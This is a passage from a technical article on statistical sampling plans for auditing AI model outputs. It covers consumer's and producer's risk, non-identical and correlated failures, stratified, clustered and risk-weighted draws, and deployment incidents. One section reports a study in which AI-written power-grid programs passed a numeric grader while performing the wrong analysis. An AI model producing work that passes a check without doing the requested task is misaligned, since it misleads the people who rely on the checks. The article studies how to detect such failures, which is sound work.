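The statistical design is less convincing than the blinding. The formula is meant for two separate groups, but here the experts and the model judged the same reports. The experts' answers also served as the standard of correctness. If those answers count as correct by definition, the audit only has to measure how often the model disagrees with them, which an attributes plan can do directly.

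### Power-grid programs that passed an automatic check

Wu and colleagues audited a different kind of grader, a program that compares numbers. AI models wrote code for 2,000 grid-analysis tasks, and the grader accepted the code if its answer matched a reference answer. But code can reach the right number by analysing the wrong network or skipping a step, and would then give wrong answers in other conditions.

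The researchers drew 610 accepted outputs and reran each program with five further checks, such as whether it used the right network and the right calculation method. Two power engineers independently reviewed the 332 outputs that these checks flagged, and agreed on 313. The team challenged every finding of a wrong analysis and dropped those that didn't hold up, so the results are more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

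When downloadable models used the researchers' full method, an estimated 18.5% of their accepted programs did not perform the requested analysis. The rate was about 45% for the smallest models and 15% for the largest. These are shares of accepted programs, so they depend both on how often the models made such mistakes and on how often the number check missed them.

A second comparison used 170 pairs of programs. In each pair, the same model had written both programs for the same task, one with the full method, which supplies relevant documentation, and one with only error messages to help it fix its code. The false-acceptance rate was 12.4% with the full method and 34.1% without it. The number check couldn't have shown this difference, because every program had passed it.

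Wu and colleagues also examined the 278 unflagged outputs and found 14 more wrong analyses, about a tenth of all the wrong ones. They needed this step to calculate the sensitivity of the five checks, which was 90%. The checks' specificity was 60%, and fewer than half of their flags were correct. The team therefore recommends using the checks to choose which programs an expert reads first, not to accept or reject programs automatically. Requiring a match ten times closer would have removed about 40% of the false acceptances and under 2% of the sound programs, but about 12% of the accepted programs would still have been wrong.

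## Whether the outputs must be identically distributed

Textbook formulas for attributes plans usually assume that the units are independent and identically distributed. Units are identically distributed if they all have the same probability of being defective. They are independent if one unit's result doesn't change the probabilities for the others. *Compound Poisson and signed compound Poisson approximations to the Markov binomial law* (2010) describes independence and identical distribution as a basic assumption of standard plans. Work on AI evaluation also makes this assumption, as when *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) defines the exact binomial confidence interval for a model's accuracy.

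A chatbot's outputs are neither identically distributed nor independent. A question about a child's drug dose is more likely to get a wrong answer than a request for a birthday poem, and one software fault can spoil thousands of replies at once. But many audits don't require identically distributed outputs. If the auditor draws a random sample from a fixed log and counts defects, the verdict on that log requires no assumptions about the outputs. A verdict on the process that produces the outputs does require them to be independent, but they still don't have to be identically distributed.

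### A random draw from a fixed log

Suppose a log holds N outputs, of which D are defective. The auditor draws n of them so that every possible set of n outputs is equally likely. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − D, n) of them contain only sound outputs. The chance of a clean sample is the second number divided by the first, which is the hypergeometric probability of no defects:

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n) = (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

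Each factor on the right is the chance that a draw is sound if all earlier draws were. The first factor is 1 − D/N. The later factors are no larger, because each earlier draw removed a sound output and left all D defective ones in the log. The product of the n factors is therefore at most (1 − D/N)^n, the formula used in the zero-defect plan.

If 100 of the 10,000 outputs in a log are defective, a sample of 299 contains no defective outputs 4.7% of the time, compared with 4.95% by the formula. If ten of 1,000 are defective, the chance is 2.8%. The formula slightly overstates the consumer's risk, so an auditor who relies on it errs toward caution.

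This calculation uses only the number of defective outputs, not how they arose. All 100 might come from one user, one hour or one broken server, and the number of clean samples would be the same. By the time the auditor draws the sample, each output is either defective or sound, and the only randomness is in the draw. A developer couldn't hide the defects by choosing where in the log to put them, unless the developer could predict or influence the draw.

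The argument fails if the draw isn't random. An auditor who takes the first 299 outputs of the day, or the most recent 299, hasn't given every set of 299 outputs the same chance of being chosen, so the verdict depends on assumptions about how the outputs resemble one another. The same is true if the auditor samples one day and applies the verdict to the whole month.

### Outputs with different chances of failing

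For a verdict on the process, the outputs themselves are random, since the same prompt may get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Let p₁ be the chance that the first sampled output is defective, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on, and let p̄ be their average. If the outputs are independent, the chance of a clean sample is the product on the left:

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)^n

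The inequality holds because the geometric mean of non-negative numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the n factors is the nth root of their product, and their arithmetic mean is 1 − p̄. Raising both to the nth power gives the inequality.

If two outputs each fail 1% of the time, the probability that both pass is 98.01%. If one never fails and the other fails 2% of the time, it is 98%. Larger differences between outputs lower the probability further. If a sample of 299 contains 290 outputs that can't fail and nine that each fail a third of the time, the average failure rate is about 1%. The sample then has no failures 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.9% if all the outputs had the same failure rate. If 296 outputs can't fail and three always do, the average is the same but the sample always contains failures.

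For a given average defect rate, a clean sample, meaning one with no defects, is less likely when some outputs are more prone to defects than others. The zero-defect plan's consumer's risk is therefore never higher than the standard calculation gives, as long as the audit is judging the average defect rate. But good processes also produce fewer clean samples, so the producer's risk rises a little.

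An auditor who writes 299 test prompts can judge only the average failure rate for those prompts. Drawing the prompts at random from real traffic extends the result to all of that traffic. Each draw then has the same chance of producing a defective output, equal to the average failure rate over the traffic, because any prompt in it could be picked. The number of defectives therefore follows the binomial formula, however much the prompts differ.

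### Hoeffding's theorem

For acceptance numbers above zero, the result comes from Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*. Let X be the number of defectives among n independent outputs with average failure probability p̄, and let B be the number if every output had probability p̄. In the form given by Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, the theorem states that

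P(X ≤ c) ≤ P(B ≤ c) if c ≤ np̄ − 1

P(X ≤ c) ≥ P(B ≤ c) if c ≥ np̄

The quantity np̄ is the expected number of defectives in the sample. The first line applies when np̄ is at least one more than the acceptance number, as it is for bad lots, and the second applies when np̄ is at most the acceptance number, as it is for good lots.

The 88-unit plan allows up to two defectives. At an average of 7% defective, the expected number is 6.16, so the first line applies and the consumer's risk can't exceed 4.9%. At 1%, the expected number is 0.88, so the second line applies and the producer's risk can't exceed 5.9%. Both of the plan's risks therefore remain valid limits when the outputs have different probabilities of failure. The table shows the effect when half the outputs never fail and the other half fail at twice the average rate.

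| Average defect rate | Accepted if all outputs are alike | Accepted if half never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 3% | 50.6% | 50.4% |
| 5% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| 7% | 4.9% | 4.4% |

For average failure rates between about 2.3% and 3.4%, neither line of the theorem applies to this plan, and the chance of acceptance can be higher or lower than it would be for identically distributed outputs. At an average of 3%, it can rise to 52.6% if two of the 88 outputs always fail and the other 86 are equally likely to fail. This pattern follows from the worst cases described in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022). The change is small, and the plan's guarantees don't cover this range.

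The variance of the count helps to explain the theorem. Tang and Tang give it as

np̄(1 − p̄) − [(p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)² + … + (pₙ − p̄)²]

The first term is the ordinary binomial variance. The bracket is zero if all the outputs are alike and grows as they differ more, which makes the count less variable. In the extreme case, every output either always fails or never does, and the count is predictable. A less variable count is less likely to be misleadingly low for a bad process or misleadingly high for a good one.

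Hoeffding's theorem also applies to samples from a fixed, finite log. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) cites an earlier result that the number of defectives in a simple random draw has the same distribution as a sum of independent trials with different probabilities. The binomial figures for the 88-unit plan are therefore safe for such a log too.

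### Confidence limits for the average

Auditors often report an upper limit on the defect rate as well as a verdict. Mattner and Tasto proved that, at any confidence level of 75% or more, the usual exact upper limit is valid for the average probability of a defect even when that probability differs between outputs. The exception is when all but one of the sampled outputs are defective, and an auditor is unlikely to need an upper limit then.

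The lower limit has a matching exception when a sample has exactly one defective output. This could matter to a customer who wants to prove that a supplier's defect rate is at least some figure. For one defective in 299, the standard 95% lower limit is 0.0172%, while the valid one is 0.0167%. In the worst case, the standard limit provides 94.9% confidence instead of 95%. Mattner and Tasto list four papers that wrongly claimed that the lower limit had no such error, and trace the mistake to an unclear remark by Hoeffding. They also proved that the exact two-sided interval is valid for the average at confidence levels of 50% or more. The interval used in AI evaluation is therefore valid even when questions differ in difficulty, as long as the answers are independent.

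An auditor who doesn't want to assume that outputs are identically distributed might instead use a better-known inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963. It is valid without that assumption but gives a loose limit here. After 299 clean outputs, its 95% upper limit on the defect rate is 7.1%, compared with 1.0% from the exact method. Lowering the limit to 1% would require 14,979 clean outputs. Bancal and Sekatski describe such general-purpose bounds as typically not optimal, and the gap from the exact method is very large when defect rates are low.

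### Outputs that fail together

Replies in separate conversations are close to independent while the model and its software stay the same, because each reply is generated with new random draws. For the auditor, they become dependent if they share a condition the auditor doesn't know about, such as a faulty server.

Suppose a fault is active on 5% of days and spoils 20% of the outputs on those days, so that 1% of outputs are defective in the long run. An auditor takes 299 outputs from a single day, expecting a process this bad to produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. But the fault is inactive on 95% of days, when the sample is certain to be clean. On the remaining days, a clean sample is practically impossible. The chance of passing is therefore about 95%.

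If the auditor drew the sample at random, a clean result supports a correct verdict on that day's log. It doesn't support the same verdict on the process, because all 299 outputs come from one day and the result depends almost entirely on which day that was.

If the fault struck each output separately, with a 5% chance of reaching it and then a 20% chance of making it defective, the long-run defect rate would still be 1%, but a sample of 299 would be clean only 5% of the time. Variation in the defect rate makes a clean sample more likely only if the whole sample shares it. The chance that a sample of n outputs is clean is then the average over days of (1 − P)^n, where P is the day's defect rate. This average is at least (1 − average P)^n, because good days raise the chance of a clean sample by more than bad days lower it.

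The problem also arises when a fault varies in degree instead of being either on or off. Chun recalculates the producer's and consumer's risks for lots whose defect rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Suppose the daily defect rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 1%. A sample of 299 outputs from one day then has a 99/398, or 25%, chance of containing no defects. The figure is the same for a Pólya process, in which each output, sound or defective, makes the next more likely to be of the same kind. *Single and Sequential Dependent Sampling Plans for the Polya Process Model* uses simulation to estimate how the risks of sampling plans change with the strength of this dependence.

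Spreading the sample over more days reduces the problem. With the on-or-off fault, ten outputs from each of 30 randomly chosen days have a 25% chance of all being clean. For one output from each of 300 days, the chance is 4.9%, if the fault occurs independently from day to day. Taking more outputs per day can't make up for sampling too few days. Each day has only a 5% chance of containing the fault, so even an auditor who graded every output would need 59 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it, as in the 59-unit zero-defect plan but with days as the units.

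### Plans for dependent production

Some dependence lasts only a short time. Statisticians often describe it with a Markov model, in which the chance that an output is defective depends only on whether the previous one was. Suppose 1% of outputs are defective in the long run, and half of the defective outputs are followed by another. The defects then come in runs averaging two outputs. There are half as many runs as defects, so a sample is more likely to miss them all. The chance that 299 consecutive outputs contain no defects is 22%, and the auditor would need 591 to bring it down to 5%. If nine in ten defective outputs are followed by another, the chance for 299 outputs is 73% and the auditor would need 2,956.

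Spacing out the sample can avoid this problem. If the auditor in the first example grades every tenth output, a defect in one sampled output has almost no effect on the chance of a defect in the next. A sample of 299 from a run of about 3,000 outputs then contains no defects 5.0% of the time. Vellaisamy and Sankar (2001), in *Sequential and systematic sampling plans for the Markov-dependent production process*, found the same trade-off in factory inspection. Their sequential plans, which let the inspector stop early, needed large samples when neighbouring units were strongly correlated. Their systematic plans needed much smaller samples but longer production runs.

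Other kinds of inspection have the same weakness. In continuous sampling, the inspector checks a fraction of the units coming off the line until a defect is found, then checks every unit. Sampath Kumar's *Note on MIL-STD-1235 (ORD) Continuous Sampling Procedures for Markov-Dependent Processes* shows that if defects tend to follow one another, the worst average quality after inspection is poorer than the standard plans specify. *The effect of correlation on chain sampling plans* examines plans meant for destructive or costly tests, and warns that their assumption of independent, identical units may not hold in high-volume production.

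An AI auditor also has to consider how long a fault might last. Grading every tenth output works for defects that come in short runs, but not for a fault that lasts all day if the whole sample comes from that day.

### Faults in deployed models

Anthropic's models have had both kinds of fault. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, according to *a postmortem of three recent issues*. A change in how the company distributed traffic made the error worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests (InfoQ, 2025). Two other faults overlapped with it, one of which corrupted the output of three models for four to nine days. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its incident record *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

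A misrouted request didn't necessarily get a bad answer. But if an auditor had counted every misrouted request as defective, a sample of 299 from early August would have contained no defects about 9% of the time, and a sample of the same size from the worst hour practically never would have. A sample from one period would therefore have been a poor guide to the defect rate in the other.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, to three changes in the software around the model, each of which affected different traffic at different times. One was an instruction, added on 16 April, that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses. LeadDev reports that it measurably reduced coding quality and that Anthropic removed it four days later. An auditor who sampled outputs only from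 the week before 16 April could not have found it.

Another change was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Anthropic, quoted in Willison 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Replies from the same session were therefore likely to fail together, so ten replies from one such session would be much weaker evidence about the process than ten from different sessions.

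None of this affects a random draw from a fixed log that covers the whole period.

### Variables plans and mixed batches

A random draw gives every sampled tablet the same chance of having any particular content, so the measurements are identically distributed even if the tablets are very different. But variables plans also assume that the measurements follow a normal distribution, and those from a mixture of good and bad tablets may not.

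Suppose 2% of the tablets in a batch hold 60% of the label claim and the rest are all close to 100%. The probability that the first ten tablets tested include no weak ones is 0.98^10, or about 82%. In that case their standard deviation is very small and they pass the content-uniformity test easily. If one of the ten is weak, their mean is about 96% and their standard deviation about 12.6, which gives an acceptance value of about 33. The laboratory then assays twenty more tablets, and the sample fails because the weak tablet is below the limit for single tablets. The batch therefore passes about 82% of the time.

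A normally distributed batch with a mean of 100% and 2% of its tablets below 75% would have a standard deviation of about 12. It would pass only about 1% of the time, because nearly every sample of ten would show the spread. Most samples of ten from the mixed batch show no sign of a problem.

Knowing the batch's true mean (99.2%) and standard deviation (about 5.6) wouldn't help. A normal distribution with these values would have about eight tablets per million below 75%, but this batch has 20,000 per million.

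ASTM's stricter procedure relies on the same assumption. The mixed batch has only an 82% chance of passing the pharmacopoeia's test, so ASTM's procedure should accept it at most 5% of the time. Yet a sample of 60 tablets contains no weak ones 30% of the time and then easily meets ASTM's limit, so the consumer's risk is six times the intended maximum. A zero-defect attributes plan with 60 tablets would also accept this batch 30% of the time, but its operating characteristic curve gives that figure, so nobody would be misled about the risk.

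Assuming a different distribution changes the sampling plan as well as its risks. In Truong and colleagues' example of moisture in milk products, the plan requires 18 units if the measurements are normal and 16 if they follow a beta distribution, and the acceptance rules differ. The inspector has to know which distribution is right before using either plan.

Steland (2014), in *Sampling Plans for Control-Inspection Schemes Under Independent and Dependent Sampling Designs*, offers a way to avoid choosing. The distribution of solar panels' power output is unknown and typically not normal, so Steland estimates its shape from many measurements taken on the production line and uses it to design a sampling plan for the panels delivered to a customer. The method can also allow for nearby panels being damaged together. But it assumes that the delivered panels have the same distribution as the earlier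 ones, apart from a shift up or down. If a new fault affects 2% of panels, the earlier measurements won't show it.

The same danger exists for AI outputs with a natural numerical measure. A forecasting model might usually be within 1% of the right answer but occasionally give a result in the wrong units. A small sample would probably contain only small errors, and a normal curve fitted to them would make the large ones seem impossible. Counting forecasts that miss by more than a set margin avoids this problem but requires a larger sample.

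### Whether to certify an average

A lot can pass on its average defect rate even if the model handles one group of prompts badly. Suppose 1% of prompts fail one time in five and the rest never fail. The average defect rate is 0.2%, and a random sample of 299 outputs contains no defects about 55% of the time. The lot then correctly passes a plan with a 1% limit, even though a fifth of the answers are defective for the people who send the error-prone prompts.

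A low average defect rate does little to limit the rate in small groups. If the overall rate is at most 1%, a group that makes up a tenth of the traffic can have a rate of up to 10%, and in a group that makes up a hundredth, every output could be defective.

The average defect rate is still the right number for some decisions. A model that gives a million replies with a defect rate of 0.2% produces 2,000 defective ones, however they are spread across prompts. A business that pays compensation for each bad answer needs to know that total, and so does a regulator comparing the harm done by two models of similar size.

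An auditor who uses an average also doesn't have to decide what the groups are. Prompts could be divided by topic, language, length or time of day, and each division would give different rates. If the groups are fine enough, each output is its own group, with a defect rate of 0% or 100%. Any useful rate is therefore an average over a group of outputs, and an auditor who reports rates by group has to decide where to stop dividing.

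Setting a limit for every group also multiplies the amount of grading, as using smaller lots does, and a good model would rarely pass all the tests. If 20 groups each have a defect rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, each passes the 299-unit plan 74% of the time, but all 20 pass only about 0.25% of the time. Plans that allow a few defective outputs would reject fewer good groups, but they need even larger samples.

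The main argument for group limits is that users don't receive a random sample of outputs. A nurse who looks after children will repeatedly ask about children's doses. If those questions fail one time in five, a nurse who asks ten of them has an 89% chance of getting at least one defective answer. If the same average defect rate of 0.2% applied evenly to all prompts, the chance would be 2%. The average is low mostly because of users who never ask such questions.

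Someone trying to misuse a model can choose the prompts that fail most often, so the average failure rate over ordinary traffic has almost no bearing on what they can achieve. Limits set for each group of prompts are also more reliable when the traffic changes, because a new mix of prompts can shift the average even if the rate within each group stays the same.

The choice of average can matter, as it does with the Claude Code faults. Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the faults affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, the service through which other companies' software uses the model. An average that included API traffic would have understated the problem for Claude Code's users.

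Drug standards control both the average content of a batch and, through the uniformity test in the USP chapter, the differences between single tablets.

An AI audit can combine the two in a similar way. The auditor can certify the overall average and set separate limits for a few groups where a failure would do serious harm or would keep reaching the same people. Finding a defect in such a group can take few outputs if the group is easy to identify and its failure rate is high. In the example above, 14 outputs drawn at random from the bad group would include at least one defect 96% of the time, compared with 45% for 299 outputs drawn from all traffic. But showing that a group's rate is below 1% usually still takes 299 outputs without a defect.

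The auditor should name these groups before seeing the results. If the auditor splits a sample of 300 into 50 groups of six afterwards, a single defect gives one group an apparent defect rate of 17%, even if all the groups are equally good. Such a result can be a reason to take a fresh sample from that group, but it isn't enough to reject the group.

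## Drawing the sample and setting its size

Once the auditor has defined the lot, written the standard and named any groups that need their own limits, the rest of the audit takes six steps.

1. Freeze the log, so that nobody can add, delete or edit an output.
2. Assign every output to a stratum, a part of the lot that the auditor samples separately. A lot with one overall limit can be a single stratum.
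3. Set a limit and a consumer's risk for each stratum, then choose a sample size and an acceptance number that satisfy both.
4. Obtain a random seed, the starting number for the program that makes the draw, from a source that nobody involved can predict.
5. Draw the sample and grade every output in it.
6. Compare the number of defective outputs in each stratum with its acceptance number.

The first three steps come before the seed because anyone who knew which outputs were in the sample could edit them, move them to another stratum or loosen the limit.

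### A simple random draw

A simple random draw from the whole log is a good default, because the auditor can compare the defect count directly with the acceptance number.

Its weakness is that small groups may hardly appear. If 2% of the outputs are about health, a sample of 300 will contain six of them on average, but about 6% of such samples will contain two or fewer.

The right sample size depends on the question. Showing that a defect rate is below 1%, with a consumer's risk of 5%, takes 299 outputs without a defect. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an auditor needs about 3,679 outputs from each of two model versions to have an 80% chance of detecting that the newer one has halved a 1% defect rate.

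### Drawing by stratum

In a stratified draw, the auditor takes a separate random sample from each part, or stratum, of the log, much as tablet makers sample at set points along a production run. This guarantees enough outputs from every stratum that matters. The strata could be topics, languages, customers, or replies with and without tool use. A log usually records language, customer and tool use, but sorting outputs by topic takes a classifier. If the classifier files some health questions under another topic, the verdict on the health stratum doesn't cover them.

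Combining several divisions multiplies the number of outputs to grade. Five topics, four languages, ten customers and two categories of tool use make 400 strata, and taking 299 outputs from each would mean grading 119,600. Dividing the log makes sense only where someone would act on a separate verdict. Dividing by customer, for example, is useful if each customer has its own system prompt and could change it.

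Stratifying does little for the precision of the overall rate when defects are rare. The earlier assistant has a defect rate of 0.5% for software, which is 90% of its traffic, and 5.5% for relationships, which is the other 10%. If the sample has the same 90:10 split, the variance of the estimated overall rate is only about 2% lower than with a simple random draw. Taking 26% of the sample from relationships would lower it by 25%, but the auditor would need rough estimates of both defect rates beforehand. The auditor would also have to weight each stratum's defect rate by its share of the log, because the sample would no longer match the log's mix.

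### Drawing whole conversations

Replies from the same conversation form a cluster, a group of units likely to fail together, so grading them gives the auditor less information than grading the same number from different conversations. Grading them together can save reading, though, because a grader usually has to read the earlier messages to judge a reply.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the units in a cluster are. It is 0 if replies from the same conversation are no more alike than replies from different ones, and 1 if they are always all sound or all defective. If a conversation has m replies and each has probability p of being defective, the variance of its number of defective replies is

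mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term is the variance for independent replies, and the second adds the covariance between every pair. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of replies by it gives the effective sample size. With 10 replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 270 independent ones.

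Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI models name individuals in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which reduced the 2,400 answers to an effective sample size of 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, drew about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation among questions from the same rule averaged 0.896, and the effective sample size was about 130.

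By contrast, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.001 within the subject categories of another benchmark, for differences between pairs of models. Even that small correlation gave a median design effect of 1.88, because each category had about 859 questions. For one pair of models, the design effect was 31.5. None of these figures comes from real conversations, so an auditor who wants to grade whole conversations should first estimate the correlation from a pilot sample.

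Underestimating the correlation within clusters is risky. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, planned checks on household records kept by community health workers in Rwanda, with each worker's households as a cluster. In their simulations, the risks of a wrong verdict often exceeded the chosen limits when the true correlation was higher than assumed, especially in plans with few clusters.

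The correlation may also change with the defect rate. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* (Hund, Bedrick and Pagano, 2015) compared three methods of planning clustered surveys. None of the methods' assumptions about how clustering changes with the overall rate appeared to match data from vaccination surveys. A correlation measured on a model with a high defect rate may therefore be wrong for a model with a low one.

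As Kaur notes, using the effective sample size in a binomial formula is only an approximation. Suppose each conversation has ten replies, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. For a zero-defect plan with a 1% limit, the approximation gives 299 × 3.7, or about 1,107 replies from 111 conversations. If failure rates vary between conversations according to a beta distribution, 70 conversations are enough. If about 3% of conversations have a failure rate of 31% and the rest never fail, the plan needs 93. No pattern of failures with this correlation requires more than 112, so the approximation is close to the worst case. Ignoring the correlation is much worse, because under the beta distribution a sample of 30 conversations would contain no defects 27% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

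Grading one reply per conversation avoids the problem, and Hund and colleagues cite health surveys that took one person per cluster for this reason. But the auditor shouldn't pick a conversation at random and then pick one of its replies, because that makes replies in long conversations less likely to be chosen. In the earlier log of 90 two-reply conversations and ten with 32 replies, if each long conversation has one defective reply, 2% of all replies are defective, but this method would find a defect in only about 0.3% of draws. Drawing directly from a list of all replies gives each the same chance of being chosen. If the log has millions of conversations, a sample of a few hundred replies will rarely include two from the same one.

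Clustering makes sense when reaching a new cluster takes a lot of money or time. In one of the Rwandan cost scenarios, each health worker added $500 and each household $10. With a correlation of 0.1, checking 15 households from each of three workers cost $1,950, compared with $10,200 for one household from each of 20 workers. Opening another chat takes a grader only a few minutes, so it is usually better to spread the sample across many chats. Clustering may make sense for an agent's work if a grader needs an hour to understand each task before judging any step.

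Whichever method auditors use, they should report the unit they counted. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of them were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not per response.

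### Favouring outputs that look risky

Most outputs in a random sample are sound, so graders spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong. A classifier can give each output a risk score so that the auditor can sample riskier outputs more often. Financial auditors do something similar in monetary unit sampling, where a $10,000 invoice is a hundred times as likely to be selected as a $100 invoice.

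The share of defects in such a sample is higher than in the log. To correct for this, the auditor divides each result by the probability of drawing that output. Suppose the auditor makes n draws from a log of N outputs, allowing repeats. Let qᵢ be the probability, on any one draw, of picking the output that came up on draw i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that output is defective and 0 if it isn't. Then

estimated defect rate = (y₁/q₁ + y₂/q₂ + … + yₙ/qₙ) / (nN)

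An output that is nine times as likely to be drawn gets a ninth of the weight if it is drawn. These two effects cancel, so the estimate is right on average however poor the risk scores are, as long as every defective output has some chance of being drawn.

Suppose a log holds a million outputs and a classifier marks 100,000 of them as risky. Of the risky outputs, 8,000 are defective, as are 2,000 of the other 900,000, so the true defect rate is 1%. The auditor makes each risky output nine times as likely to be drawn as each of the others, so half the draws come from the risky group. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 41 defective outputs on average, compared with 10 in a simple random sample of the same size. Each sampled defect from the risky group stands for 200 defects in the log, and each of the others stands for 1,800.

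Finding four times as many defects reduces the standard error by only 28%, from 0.31 to 0.23 percentage points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from defects the classifier missed. The sample contains only about one of these on average, and each adds 0.18 percentage points to the estimate.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. It estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. Each item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and its risk score:

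weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect the draw, and the small constant ε keeps low-scoring items in it. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. An AI model then judges the sampled items without using the risk scores, and the estimator corrects for the sampling weights. Because the system stores a breakdown of each sampled item's views, one sample can also provide rates by country, age of content or part of the site.

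Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year. In three policy areas, using the risk scores multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with weighting by views alone. The company keeps its violation rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues simulated the effect on precision. They created 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, and drew samples of 10,000.

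Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the 95% interval about 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. But at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. A few items with low scores had such large weights that they dominated the estimate. When the researchers made the scores much less accurate, the interval at γ = 1 became 63% wider, but the estimates were still right on average.

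A weighted draw is better for estimating a rate than for an ordinary accept-or-reject plan. In the example with a million outputs, the auditor can't accept the log after 299 clean draws, because the classifier might have missed every defect. In that case, a log with 1% defective outputs could yield a defect on only 0.56% of draws, and the zero-defect plan would need 538 draws. If the classifier works well, this larger plan rejects too many good logs. It would accept a log with the same pattern of defects at a tenth of the rate only 11% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple random draw of 299. The auditor can avoid this conflict by using a simple random sample for the verdict and a weighted one to find and study defects.

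### A week's log in three strata

Suppose a company audits one week of its assistant's replies. The log contains 60,000 replies about health, 700,000 about software and 240,000 about everything else. The company sets a limit of 1% defective for each of these three strata, with a consumer's risk of 5%, and will accept the week's log only if all three pass. A simple random sample of 299 replies would include only about 18 about health, so the auditor samples each stratum separately.

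The next choice is the acceptance number. For each acceptance number, the table shows the smallest sample that meets the limit and how often all three strata would pass if they had the same true defect rate. These figures assume a perfect grader.

| Defects allowed per stratum | Replies per stratum | Replies in all | All pass at 0.1% defective | All pass at 0.3% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 897 | 41% | 7% |
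| 1 | 473 | 1,419 | 77% | 20% |
| 2 | 628 | 1,884 | 92% | 36% |

At a true defect rate of 0.1%, one stratum passes the 299-reply plan with probability 0.999^299, or 74%. All three strata pass with probability 0.74³, or about 41%. The week's log would therefore fail the zero-defect plan more often than not, even though the defect rate in every stratum is only a tenth of the permitted rate.

With 628 replies, the probabilities of zero, one and two defects are 53.3%, 33.5% and 10.5%. They add up to 97.4%, and 0.974³ is about 92%. At the 1% limit the same sum is 4.98%, so the consumer's risk is still below 5%.

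The larger plan requires 987 more replies, which slightly more than doubles the grading. That is probably worthwhile if each rejection leads to an investigation or takes the assistant offline. If earlier audits suggest the true rate is closer to 0.01%, the smaller plan is good enough, since all three strata would pass it 91% of the time.

The company chooses the larger plan. The graders find one defective reply in the health stratum, none in the software stratum and two in the remaining stratum, and all three strata pass. The 95% upper limits on their defect rates are about 0.75%, about 0.48% and just under 1%, respectively.

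To estimate the overall defect rate, the auditor has to weight each stratum's rate by its share of the log. The health stratum makes up 6% of the log and the mixed stratum 24%, so the estimate is 0.06 × 1/628 + 0.24 × 2/628, or about 0.09%. Dividing the three defects by all 1,884 sampled replies would give 0.16%, because the sample heavily underrepresents software replies.

### When several verdicts need a correction

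When every stratum has to pass, three tests with a 5% risk each carry a combined risk of at most 5%, not nearly 15%. If the health stratum is at its 1% limit, the log can be accepted only if that stratum passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other tests can only lower the chance of acceptance.

*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) proves this for any number of requirements, whether or not the tests are independent. One of its examples is upholstery fabric that must meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. The consumer's risk is highest when one property just fails its standard and all the others are excellent. In the three-stratum audit, the chance of wrongly accepting the log is 4.98% if one stratum is 1% defective and the other two have no defects, but about 0.01% if all three are 1% defective.

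This protection increases the producer's risk of having an acceptable model rejected. FDA guidance on clinical trials makes the same point about drugs that have to succeed on two separate measures. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each measure and the results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of success on both. FDA recommends larger trials and rejects relaxing the standard for each measure, because the drug has to be shown to work on both. The same reasoning favours the 628-reply plan over a looser limit for each stratum.

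If the auditor instead issues a separate certificate for each stratum that passes, the chance of wrongly issuing at least one grows with the number of defective strata. If all three strata are 1% defective, each has a 4.98% chance of wrongly getting a certificate, so the chance that at least one does is 14%. With 20 such strata, it would be 64%. FDA requires a correction in the equivalent case, where success on any one measure would be enough to show that a drug works.

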